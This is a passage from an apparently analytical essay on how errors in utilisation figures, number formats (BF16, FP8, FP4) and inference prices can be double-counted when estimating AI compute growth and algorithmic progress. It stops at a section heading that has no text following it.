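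Although the averages are close, the figures for single jobs can contain large errors. One job on 288 chips reported an MFU of 54.27%, among the best in the fleet, but the hardware counters showed 25.58%. The model compressed its data from a width of 2,048 to 512 before passing it to specialised sub-networks, but the software calculated their FLOP as if the width were still 2,048. The corrected formula gave an MFU of 18.45%. An outsider who relied on the original figure would have overstated the job's training compute by a factor of 2.9 and understated the efficiency of its methods by the same factor.

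In another case the two figures differed because they measured different things. For a model that generates images and video, the reported figure was 26%, against 34% on the counters. To save memory, the software discarded intermediate results and calculated them again later. Pedersen and colleagues added these repeated operations to the FLOP count, which brought the reported figure to 33%. However, MFU usually counts only the operations that training needs, and by that definition 26% was right. Either definition is usable if an analyst keeps to it, but switching from the usual one to the one that includes repeated operations between two years would create a false gain of almost 1.3 times.

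The study also describes a job on 256 H100s that ran slowly because someone had left on a debugging option that made the chips check every exchange of data. Turning it off improved utilisation 2.5-fold. Someone who saw only the speed-up might have mistaken it for a major innovation.

### The long-run record

Utilisation shows little sign of a trend over longer periods. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.2, so it may not have risen at all. If the central estimate is right, utilisation accounted for about 7% of the growth in training compute.

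A commenter on *The nature of LLM algormithic progress (v2)* collected five published utilisation results from 2019 to 2025 and found that they varied less than twofold. The commenter says the AI model Claude wrote most of the comment. The table below lists these results with GPT-3 and two figures from 2026.

| Training run or system | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
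| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 | 19.6% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,000 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 | 39% |
| BaGuaLu-2 | 2026 | 128 to 12,288 | 32.9% on average |
| xAI's chips | 2026 | about 500,000 | 11% |

Adding GPT-3 widens the range to 2.8-fold, so the commenter's result depends partly on which runs are included. But utilisation has still changed far less than the number of chips. The 2019 figure comes from a single chip, which lost no time waiting for other chips, yet Llama 4 exceeded that figure on 32,000 chips.

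The 11% figure for xAI comes from an internal memo described to The Information. A researcher at a rival company called it appallingly low, but also said most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%. The figure seems to cover the company's chips in general. If so, it includes quiet periods when researchers study their results, so comparing it with the MFU of a single run would be unfair.

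### A cluster that grows fourfold

Suppose a laboratory expands its cluster from 10,000 chips to 40,000 of the same type. Utilisation drops from 40% to 25%, then returns to 40% after a year of tuning. Multiplying the number of chips by utilisation gives the number of chips that would do the same work at 100% utilisation.

| | Before the expansion | Just after it | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
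| Chips | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Equivalent of fully used chips | 4,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |

The cluster's useful rate grows 2.5 times and then 1.6 times, or 4 times in all. An outside analyst may see four times as many chips and also hear that the laboratory's engineers made training 1.6 times faster. If the analyst treats the speed-up as algorithmic progress and multiplies it by the growth in chips, the result is 4 × 1.6, or 6.4, instead of 4.

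Both figures are accurate, but they start at different times. The growth in chips runs from before the expansion, and the speed-up runs from just after it. Write U₀ for utilisation before the expansion, U₁ for utilisation just after it and U₂ for utilisation after tuning. The change over the whole period is:

U₂ / U₀ = (U₁ / U₀) × (U₂ / U₁) = 0.625 × 1.6 = 1

The analyst counted the recovery in utilisation (a factor of 1.6) but left out the fall (a factor of 0.625). Every factor in the product must therefore cover the same period. If that period runs from before the expansion to the end of tuning, chips contribute a factor of 4 and utilisation a factor of 1. If it starts just after the expansion, chips contribute 1 and utilisation 1.6.

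The estimate is wrong by a factor of U₀ / U₁, which depends only on how far utilisation fell. In the ByteDance tests, utilisation fell from 59.1% to 55.2% with four times as many chips, which would produce an error of a factor of 1.07. A fall from 40% to 25% would produce a factor of 1.6. That fall is much steeper, but the pipeline example shows that it could happen if the batch stays fixed and nobody adapts the schedule. Repeating the error over three such expansions would inflate the total by a factor of 1.6³, or about 4.

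Moving to a newer chip can produce the same mistake. An H100 has 3.17 times the BF16 peak of an A100, and software made GPT-3 training on the H100 1.59 times faster during 2024 by raising utilisation from 34% to 54%. The A100 had already reached 43.3% on the same model in the test with 8,192 chips, so the gain per chip from the A100 to the tuned H100 is 3.17 × 54 / 43.3, or about 4. Multiplying 3.17 by 1.59 gives 5, which is too high because the H100 started the year at lower utilisation than the A100 had reached. This comparison is rough because the H100 cluster had only 128 chips. A smaller A100 cluster would probably have had higher utilisation, which would make the true gain smaller and the error larger.

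### When analysts assume a constant utilisation

A change in utilisation can also be counted under the wrong factor even if no one reports a speed-up. If analysts assume the same utilisation for every year, such as Erdil and Besiroglu's 30%, any real rise ends up in the residual.

Suppose that each year chip-hours on equivalent chips triple, utilisation grows by a factor of 1.1 (Epoch's central estimate), and better methods halve the FLOP needed. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.1 × 2 = 6.6. An analyst who assumes constant utilisation records a threefold growth in compute and attributes the remaining factor of 2.2 to better methods. The total is still correct, but the analyst slightly overstates the gain from methods by including the gain from utilisation.

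The misallocation becomes double-counting if a second analyst multiplies the old residual by a better compute series, perhaps one built from developers' own FLOP counts. That series grows 3.3 times a year, so the product is 7.26. This is too high by a factor of 1.1 a year, which compounds to 1.8 over six years. At the upper end of Epoch's interval, 1.2 a year, it would reach 3.

The estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues (2024) avoids this problem because it does not use chip-hours. The risk is greatest for recent models whose developers keep the numbers of parameters and tokens secret. For such a model, an assumed MFU of 40% could be far off in either direction. If the actual MFU were 11%, the assumption would overstate the run's compute 3.6 times and make its methods look less efficient by the same factor.

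### The Red Queen objection

Recording a factor of 1 for utilisation may seem unfair to the engineers who spent a year restoring it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares their work to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where it takes all one's running to stay in the same place. Chips keep getting faster and clusters keep growing, so holding utilisation steady takes a lot of work. From the outside, the company appears to have more compute and no new ideas, even though much of that compute would have been wasted without the engineers' ideas.

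The objection is right that the tuning was valuable, but it concerns a different comparison. Growth accounting compares two dates, and utilisation was 40% at both. The value of the tuning comes from comparing the tuned cluster with the same cluster left at 25%, which gives a factor of 1.6. An analyst who credits the engineers with that 1.6 can credit the new chips with only 2.5, because that is how much the chips would have raised the useful rate without the tuning. The two factors multiply to the correct total of 4. Double-counting arises when an analyst credits the chips with the full 4, which they reached only after the tuning, and then credits the tuning as well. Byrnes also prefers to count the recovery as growth in compute, to avoid this error.

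The choice of account matters for forecasts in which chips and software no longer advance together. If the supply of chips stops growing, clusters stop expanding and utilisation has no new drops to recover from. The laboratory in the example could not then expect another 1.6-fold recovery every year. It could only improve on its 40% utilisation, and reaching MegaScale's 55% would be a one-time gain of about 1.4-fold. If the cluster keeps growing but tuning slows, the forecast has to include the falls in utilisation.

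The gains from such work are also limited. For a fixed setup, Byrnes guesses that optimisation could bring a factor of 20 over a careless first version, and perhaps a factor of 3 even many months later. These guesses include gains from sources other than utilisation, such as lower-precision number formats. The BF16 gain of 1.59 during the H100's second year on the market is well below 3. Patel and Nishball also found that training of the small Llama 3 8B model sped up only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, which is consistent with gains on a given chip running out.

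### The economists' dispute over idle machines

Economists faced the same accounting problem in the 1960s. To calculate the Solow residual, they needed to know how much capital had grown, and they usually measured capital as the stock of buildings and machines. If factories ran the same machines for more hours, output rose but measured capital did not, so the extra output was counted as higher productivity.

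Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches tried to correct this and several other errors in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), which studied the US private economy from 1945 to 1965. Growth in inputs explained about 52% of the growth in output with conventional measurements and about 97% after their corrections, which left almost nothing for productivity growth to explain. Their correction for utilisation relied on data about how intensively manufacturers used their electric motors.

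In 1969, Edward Denison objected that Jorgenson and Griliches had based this correction on evidence about motors in manufacturing but applied it to capital throughout the economy, including kinds of capital for which motors are poor evidence. In their 1972 reply, Jorgenson and Griliches defended the aim of measuring what capital actually contributes, but they reduced the correction, and the residual became sizeable again.

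In AI, the chips correspond to the stock of machines, and training compute to the work the machines do. Economists disagreed about how to divide a known growth in output, so any error credited growth to the wrong factor without changing the total. AI researchers often lack a direct measure of total progress and build one by multiplying the factors, so the same error can inflate their totals. They have an advantage over economists when a developer publishes the model's size and the number of tokens, because they can then calculate the operations in the training run. Without those figures, they must borrow a utilisation rate from elsewhere, and Denison's objection applies to them too. For example, an MFU of 54% on 128 H100s in Nvidia's own cluster is weak evidence of the utilisation a company achieves with half a million chips.

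## Number formats: when low-bit arithmetic is hardware and when it is method

A chip has a different peak speed, and so a different utilisation, for each number format. When engineers switch an H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, it performs more operations per second, but each is less accurate. An analyst can record this one change as faster hardware, better utilisation, more training compute or a better method, and so may count it more than once.

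### How the formats work

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that sets its exact value. BF16 uses 1, 8 and 7 bits for these parts. The most common FP8 format uses 1, 4 and 3, and its largest value is 448. FP4 uses 1, 2 and 1, so it can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

To make so few values usable, software groups the numbers into small blocks and stores a scale factor with each block. If the largest number in a block is 12, dividing it by a scale factor of 2 gives 6, the FP4 maximum. The software also divides the other numbers by 2 and rounds each result to the nearest FP4 value, so 9.5 is stored as 4, which represents 8, and 0.4 is stored as 0. This rounding is called quantisation.

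The two main 4-bit formats are MXFP4 and Nvidia's NVFP4. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers, and each block has a scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with finer scales, plus one more scale for the whole matrix, as Nvidia explains in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits, and the same wiring can carry more of them each second. A chip designed for a format with half the bits can therefore reach about twice the peak FLOP/s. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips, Nvidia lists 360 quadrillion FLOP/s in BF16, 720 in FP8 and 1,440 in FP4. These figures assume sparsity, a feature that skips half the multiplications and is rarely used in training. Without sparsity, the peaks are 180, 360 and 720. Comparing the FP4 peak with sparsity to the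 BF16 peak without it would give an eightfold gain instead of a fourfold one.

### What a low-bit operation is worth

Rounding errors make a model learn less from each operation. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured this loss by training 465 small language models in formats from 3 to 16 bits. They found that a model trained with P bits behaves like a smaller model:

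effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the actual number of parameters, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because training rounds the parameters, the intermediate results and the data stored for attention. If the compute needed for an operation is proportional to its bits, the best format under this law is 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. Going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times larger.

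Kumar and colleagues fitted the law mostly to integer formats. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the law poorly predicts results for low-bit floating-point formats.

Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, gave the training data a discount of its own. With their MXFP4 method, a model of 30 million parameters learned as if it had 0.64 times as many parameters and 0.94 times as much data as an FP8 model. Training compute is proportional to the product of parameters and data, so a 4-bit operation was worth about 0.60 of an 8-bit one. Their software trained up to 1.8 times faster than FP8, which leaves a net gain of only about 1.08. (This is rough, because they measured the speed on much larger layers.)

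A newer law adds errors that further training cannot remove. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, illustrate these errors with a single parameter whose best value is 0.25, but which the format rounds to a whole number. Training keeps pushing the rounded value between 0 and 1, so the average loss never settles at the best level the format allows. Their law is:

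L = (A / (ρ_N × N)^α + B / (ρ_D × D)^β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

The discounts ρ_N and ρ_D apply to parameters and data, ε_f and ε_b are the lasting errors from the forward and backward passes, and γ is now just a fitted exponent. The other symbols mean the same as in the scaling law of Ho and colleagues. In the fits, the lasting errors add up to 0.0025 for 8-bit MXFP8 and 0.0227 for the best NVFP4 method, about nine times as much.

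The table uses these constants to show how many BF16 operations would reach the same loss as one low-bit operation, if the BF16 run had the same ratio of data to parameters.

| Operations in the run | MXFP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 3.3 × 10²¹ | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 3.3 × 10²³ | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The discount grows because the other errors shrink in larger runs while the lasting errors stay the same. The largest experimental run used about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so only the first row lies within the tested range and the last row is a long extrapolation. Kim and colleagues conclude that the best format depends on the budget, contrary to Kumar and colleagues. If NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast, their law implies that using 8 bits throughout is better for budgets above about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

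### Four places to enter one change

The H100 benchmarks of Patel and Nishball show how much speed a format change brings in practice. At the December 2024 utilisation rates of 54% in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8, switching to FP8 raised the achieved speed by a factor of:

2 × 39.5 / 54 = 1.46

The peak doubled, but utilisation fell to 73% of its earlier value. In January 2024 the same switch would have given a 1.74-fold gain, because the BF16 software was still much less efficient. The gain from switching formats therefore depends on how well engineers have tuned the software for the old one.

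An analyst could enter the switch in any of four places:

| Factor | How the switch appears | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | The analyst uses the FP8 peak | 2 |
| Utilisation | The analyst compares FP8 speed with the BF16 peak, so utilisation appears to rise from 54% to 79% | 1.46 |
| FLOP count | The chips perform more operations in the same time | 1.46 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | The analyst mistakes a saving in chip-hours for a better method | 1.46, less the loss of quality |

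The correct factors are 2 for the peak and 0.73 for utilisation, and their product, 1.46, equals the growth in the FLOP count. An analyst who doubles the peak but keeps utilisation at 54% overstates training compute by a factor of 1.37. Multiplying the doubled peak by the engineers' reported speed-up of 1.46 gives 2.9, twice the true gain in speed.

Pedersen and colleagues estimated utilisation from hardware counters that don't show which number format a job used. They designed the measure to work in every format, so a reading of 40% on an H100 could mean about 400 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 or 800 trillion in FP8.

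### The argument that the gain is hardware

A format with fewer bits saves little time on a chip that has no circuits for it. Nvidia added FP8 units with its Ada and Hopper chips, and FP4 units with Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200. Blackwell also supports a 6-bit format, but runs it no faster than an 8-bit one. It runs FP4 at four times the BF16 rate, while its successor in the GB300 runs FP4 at six times the BF16 rate. Training methods cannot explain the 6-bit format's lack of speedup over 8-bit or the GB300's higher FP4 ratio.

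Using fewer bits does not by itself speed up training, even on a chip that supports the format. Castro and colleagues report that a direct implementation of their 4-bit method on Blackwell would be slower than 16-bit training, because scaling and rounding add work. They had to combine these steps in one kernel to make the method fast. This somewhat weakens the argument for counting the speed-up as a hardware gain, since it also depends on software.

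MLPerf is an industry contest that measures how long it takes to train a model to a set quality. Nvidia reports that in one round, 512 GB200 chips trained Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast as 512 H100s when both used FP8. In the next round, NVFP4 and other software improvements raised this to 3.2 times. This further gain came on the same chips, so an engineer could reasonably report it as a 1.4-fold software gain.

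However, an analyst may already have counted FP4 in the hardware. The GB200's FP4 peak is about five times the H100's FP8 peak. Multiplying 5 by 1.4 gives 7, more than twice the measured gain of 3.2. This multiplication counts the move to 4 bits twice and ignores the fall in utilisation.

### The argument that the gain is method

Castro and colleagues compared several training methods on the same small models and found large differences. After 100 tokens per parameter, their method reached a loss of 3.30, while Jetfire, which was designed for 8-bit integers and adapted to FP4, did much worse at 6.76. Another method, LSS, failed in most runs. *QuEST* (2025) likewise found that a better method moved the best trade-off between accuracy and model size to about 4 bits.

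FP8 also spread slowly after chips supported it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that no large open-source model had used FP8 training before DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's need for custom kernels as a sign that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. That inference is plausible but not conclusive, because developers also write custom kernels for speed.

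Nvidia's comparison of two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, measures the contribution of numerical design more cleanly because both have the same peak speed on Blackwell. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, training in MXFP4 took 1.36 trillion tokens to match the loss that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion. An MXFP4 operation was therefore worth about 0.74 of an NVFP4 operation, although both count equally in a FLOP total.

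The two arguments are compatible because a useful speed-up requires both a chip with FP4 units and a method that keeps 4-bit training from diverging. If the chip must do the arithmetic in 16 bits, even a stable 4-bit method brings no speed-up. An estimate can therefore credit the whole gain to either the hardware or the method by assuming the other is already in place.

### FP8 training in DeepSeek-V3

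DeepSeek trained V3 on Hopper chips, which have FP8 units but add up the products with limited precision. *To FP8 and Back Again* gives that precision as 14 bits. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the problem by moving the partial sums to 32-bit arithmetic after every four matrix instructions. They also used a separate scale for each group of 128 values.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) tests its FP8 training method on two smaller models, of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained in both FP8 and BF16. The relative difference in loss stayed below 0.25%, which is good evidence that the complete method reduces quality only slightly. The test doesn't show how much the method sped up training, or what the FP8 units would have achieved with a simpler method.

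### 4-bit pretraining

In early tests, 4-bit training seemed to cause almost no loss in model quality. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) compared FP4 with BF16 on models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and found nearly equal results after 100 billion tokens. But problems can appear later in training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Even with the best method tested, an 8-billion-parameter model with all its linear layers in NVFP4 diverged after 300 billion tokens.

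Nvidia's longest published test trained a model of 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The gap in loss stayed below 1% for most of the run and ended slightly above 1.5%. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding tests, the NVFP4 model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, though Nvidia suspects noise in the evaluation.

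| Experiment | Comparison | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 16 and 230 billion parameters | FP8 with BF16 | below 0.25% |
| Nvidia, 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | NVFP4 with FP8 | slightly above 1.5% |
| Nvidia, 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | NVFP4 with BF16 | about 1.5% |
| Nvidia, 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | MXFP4 with BF16 | about 2.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | NVFP4 with BF16 | below 1.2% |
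| Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | NVFP4 with BF16 | below 0.81% |

Agrusa and colleagues changed only the method. Theirs left a gap 0.24 percentage points smaller than Nvidia's 2025 method did on the 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.36 points smaller on the larger one.

A gap of about 1% in loss can be equivalent to losing a substantial share of the training compute, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In the smallest case calculated from Kim and colleagues' law, a gap of 1.1% is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute.

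These runs were also not entirely in 4 bits. Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers of its 12-billion-parameter model in BF16, as well as the attention calculations. If each linear layer needs the same amount of arithmetic, the greatest possible speed-up of those layers over BF16 on a GB200 is:

1 / (0.16 + 0.84 / 4) = 2.7

Using the full FP4 peak for such a run would overstate the hardware's capacity by almost half.

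### Models released in 4-bit weights

A model can have 4-bit weights (parameters) even if none of its training used 4-bit arithmetic. Developers often train in 16 bits and round the weights afterwards, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. Others round the weights during training so that the model adapts to the rounding. Kumar and colleagues point out that rounding during training saves no training compute, because the chips still multiply in high precision. An analyst who assumes that a developer trained a 4-bit model at the chips' peak FP4 speed could overstate its training compute fourfold.

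The case for crediting hardware is weaker when the gain comes from storing weights in fewer bits, since smaller weights save memory on any chip. When a model serves only a few requests at once, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so storing them in 4 bits can speed up the model even without 4-bit arithmetic units. This gain should be counted in the cost of using the model, not in its training compute.

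Rounding after training still lowers a model's quality. Kumar and colleagues found that the loss grows with the amount of training data and shrinks with the size of the model. When a small model is trained on a lot of text, more training eventually makes the rounded version worse. An efficiency estimate should therefore use the scores of the version it describes. If it pairs the 16-bit model's scores with the 4-bit model's running cost, it leaves out this loss.

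### Two ways to count

An analyst can avoid these errors by counting native operations, those the chips perform in whatever format, and discounting them for lost quality. With the H100 figures, switching to FP8 yields 1.46 times as many operations from the same chip-hours. If each FP8 operation is worth 0.97 of a BF16 operation, as in the smallest case above, the gain is a factor of 1.46 × 0.97, or 1.42.

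The alternative is to count all operations in 16-bit equivalents and list the format as a separate factor. Each low-bit operation then counts as the fraction of a BF16 operation that the chip could do in the same time. Kim and colleagues measure training cost this way. In the example, an FP8 operation counts as 1/1.46 of a BF16 operation, so the same chip-hours yield the same compute as before. The format factor combines the speed-up and the discount, which again gives 1.42.

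Kumar and colleagues use a simpler conversion based on the number of bits, which makes an FP8 operation worth half a BF16 one. This also gives the same total:

| Convention | Compute | Format factor or discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native operations | 1.46 | 0.97 | 1.42 |
| 16-bit equivalents, by achieved speed | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 16-bit equivalents, by number of bits | 0.73 | 1.94 | 1.42 |

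The conversion rate cancels out. If s is the rate and q is the quality discount, the converted count is the native count divided by s, and the format factor is s × q, so their product is always the native count multiplied by q. Mixing conventions counts the speed-up twice. For example, multiplying the native count of 1.46 by the format factor of 1.42 gives about 2.1.

Analysts can also count the quality discount twice. When they estimate algorithmic efficiency from the parameters and tokens of models trained in FP8, any quality lost to rounding already lowers the estimate. A separate discount would then make the total too low.

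Native counting is easier when a developer publishes a model's size and number of tokens. The 16-bit convention suits estimates based on chips and hours, and it is safer for forecasts because it keeps the format gain separate. Moving from BF16 to FP4 quadruples the GB200's peak FLOP/s, but a developer can make that move only once. A forecaster who extends a trend in peak FLOP/s that includes this gain implicitly assumes that formats will keep getting shorter, although FP4 already uses only four bits.

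## Prices: what a fall in the cost per token contains

Developers often keep the size and training compute of their models secret, but the prices for using them are public, so analysts often cite falling prices as evidence of algorithmic progress. But prices also fall because of cheaper chips, shorter number formats, hardware that sits idle less or lower profit margins, and an analyst may already have counted some of these as growth in compute. Prices also reflect the cost of running a finished model, known as serving or inference, which can fall without any saving in training.

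### The price as a product

Providers usually charge per million tokens, with one price for the input that a model reads and a higher one for the output that it writes. An average price per token breaks down as follows:

price per token = (cost of a chip-hour / tokens per chip-hour) × margin factor

The margin factor is the price divided by the provider's cost. A provider with a gross margin of 50% keeps half its revenue after paying for the chips, so its margin factor is 2.

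SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* calculates the cost of running two versions of a Chinese language model that share the same architecture. It estimates that an hour on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs $1.95. In the cheapest configuration, each chip processed 3,879 input and output tokens a second, or about 14 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.14.

The number of tokens per chip-hour depends on the hardware, the software and the model:

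tokens per chip-hour = 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation / FLOP per token

A shorter number format raises a chip's peak FLOP/s. Serving needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter in use. Kimi uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, so each token takes about 64 billion FLOP, excluding attention. At 3,879 tokens a second, the B200 performs 0.25 quadrillion useful FLOP/s, less than 3% of its 4-bit peak of 9 quadrillion.

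Utilisation is so low because the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters and stored context from memory. Serving software reduces this waste by batching requests, so that each read of the parameters serves many users. When four B200s handled four requests at a time, a million tokens cost $0.57 and each user received 111 tokens a second. With 64 requests, the cost fell to $0.14, but each user received 32 tokens a second. A provider can therefore cut its cost per token about fourfold just by serving each user more slowly.

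### A tenfold fall, taken apart

Suppose the price of a model that reaches a given test score falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens. The table shows how much each cause contributes to this hypothetical fall, with shares calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Cause | Factor | Price after this step | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 1.5 | $6.67 | 18% |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 1.6 | $4.17 | 20% |
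| Serving software and utilisation | 1.5 | $2.78 | 18% |
| Thinner margin | 1.1 | $2.53 | 4% |
| The model itself | about 2.5 | $1.00 | 40% |

Hardware, number format, software and margin together account for a factor of about 4. That leaves a factor of 10/4, or 2.5, for the model, which now needs fewer operations per token to reach the same score.

An analyst who removes only chip price-performance is left with a factor of 6.7 and might call all of it algorithmic. If the analyst then multiplies it by growth in serving compute, measured in operations actually performed, the product counts the gains from 4-bit arithmetic and better utilisation twice, because that growth already includes them. Together, these gains are a factor of 1.6 × 1.5, or 2.4.

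An analyst can also remove too much. If the price-performance series uses the peak speed of each chip's fastest format, it already includes the 4-bit gain. Dividing by 1.6 again would leave a factor of only 1.6 for the model instead of 2.5.

The price of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use.

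### Prices at a fixed benchmark score

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers chose a score, such as GPT-4's, and selected each later model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had. They then fitted an exponential trend to those models' prices. The prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50.

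GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted trend shows the price of reaching GPT-4's score falling 40-fold per year.

The highest rates come from short periods. On the same benchmark, the price of matching GPT-4o fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, a 62-fold drop across only four models. Extending the fitted trend to a full year gives a drop of nearly 900-fold, but nobody observed one that large.

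Epoch AI did not model the causes, and found no clear evidence that thinner margins explained the fall in prices. It also warned that developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks, which would make some cheap models look better than they are.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which takes account of how many tokens each model uses. They combined token counts with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted this equation:

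ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and β₂ measures how the cost changes over time when the score stays the same. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, so the cost fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the factor is 11.7, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, the data are too sparse to establish that the cost fell.

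These rates are far below Epoch AI's median. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons: they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, their data start later, and they had many more models per benchmark. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because they use many tokens. But it checked six of its trends against the cost of running the benchmark and found broadly similar falls, so token use probably explains only part of the gap.

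Token prices fall much more slowly when performance is not held fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, so they fall by a factor of 1.9 and 1.6 a year, respectively. Customers in these tiers get much of the progress as better models instead of lower prices.

### Removing hardware and competition

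Gundlach and colleagues then tried to isolate the algorithmic part. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Any company can serve such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the chips. They divided the fall in these models' prices by the improvement in hardware.

| Annual fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
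|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open-weight models, after removing hardware | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The remaining factor of about 3 a year has wide intervals, 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME.

The hardware correction seems slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year, so they divide by 1/0.7, or 1.43. But the Epoch AI analysis they cite reports that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave factors of 3.5 and 3.6.

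The choice of hardware series matters about as much. That analysis uses the purchase price of a server when its chips came out. A newer series from Epoch AI, which weights chips by their sales, shows performance per dollar growing by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Dividing by 1.49 leaves about 3.1 on both benchmarks. Most of this growth came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. Dividing by 2 would leave only 2.3, which is probably too low because providers still use older chips alongside new ones.

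Providers that rent chips face another set of prices. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose 40% from its low in October 2025. Renting the same chip became more expensive while hardware on sale offered more performance per dollar.

Gundlach and colleagues don't remove gains from serving software or number formats. Using the newer Epoch AI series would not remove the format gain either, because it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that runs twice as fast with half the bits scores the same. If software and formats together contributed a factor of 1.5 a year, which is only a guess, the yearly factor due to the models would fall from 3.2 to about 2.1.

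The assumption about competition could bias the estimate in the other direction. Nishball and colleagues report that margins are widening at companies such as Fireworks and Baseten, which serve open models. If margins were already widening during the study period, prices would have fallen less than costs.

The result also depends on which models are in the sample. The figures above exclude any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, so the factor of 3 describes the best deals available rather than the typical model. With all open-weight models included, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the hardware correction alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the excluded models were pursuing other goals, such as speed.

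Prices also fell unevenly across performance levels. Among all models, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

### Distillation as a cause

Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly, including better training data and distillation. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main explanation for the threefold yearly fall. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them also improve and reach scores that used to require a bigger model.

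A commenter objected that distillation should bring only a one-time gain unless the method itself improves. The first distilled models were much better than other models of their size, but since then, the commenter argued, small and large models have improved together. For example, the gap between Google's small Gemini 3 Flash and large Gemini 3 Pro is presumably about the same as the gap between their 2.5 versions.

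Byrnes replied with a hypothetical example in which one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two small models might reach the same scores because the better teacher makes up for the smaller size. The second would need 2.5 times fewer operations per token, with the same method of distillation. The commenter accepted that distillation into a model of fixed size could keep improving in this way.

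The reply shows how the gain could continue, but neither side measured how much of the threefold fall comes from that gain. In the reply's account, the gain also depends on better teachers. If a teacher is better because its developer used more training compute, the student's lower cost partly reflects that compute. Multiplying the fall in serving cost by growth in training compute would then count some of the same growth twice.

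### The same model on different hardware or software

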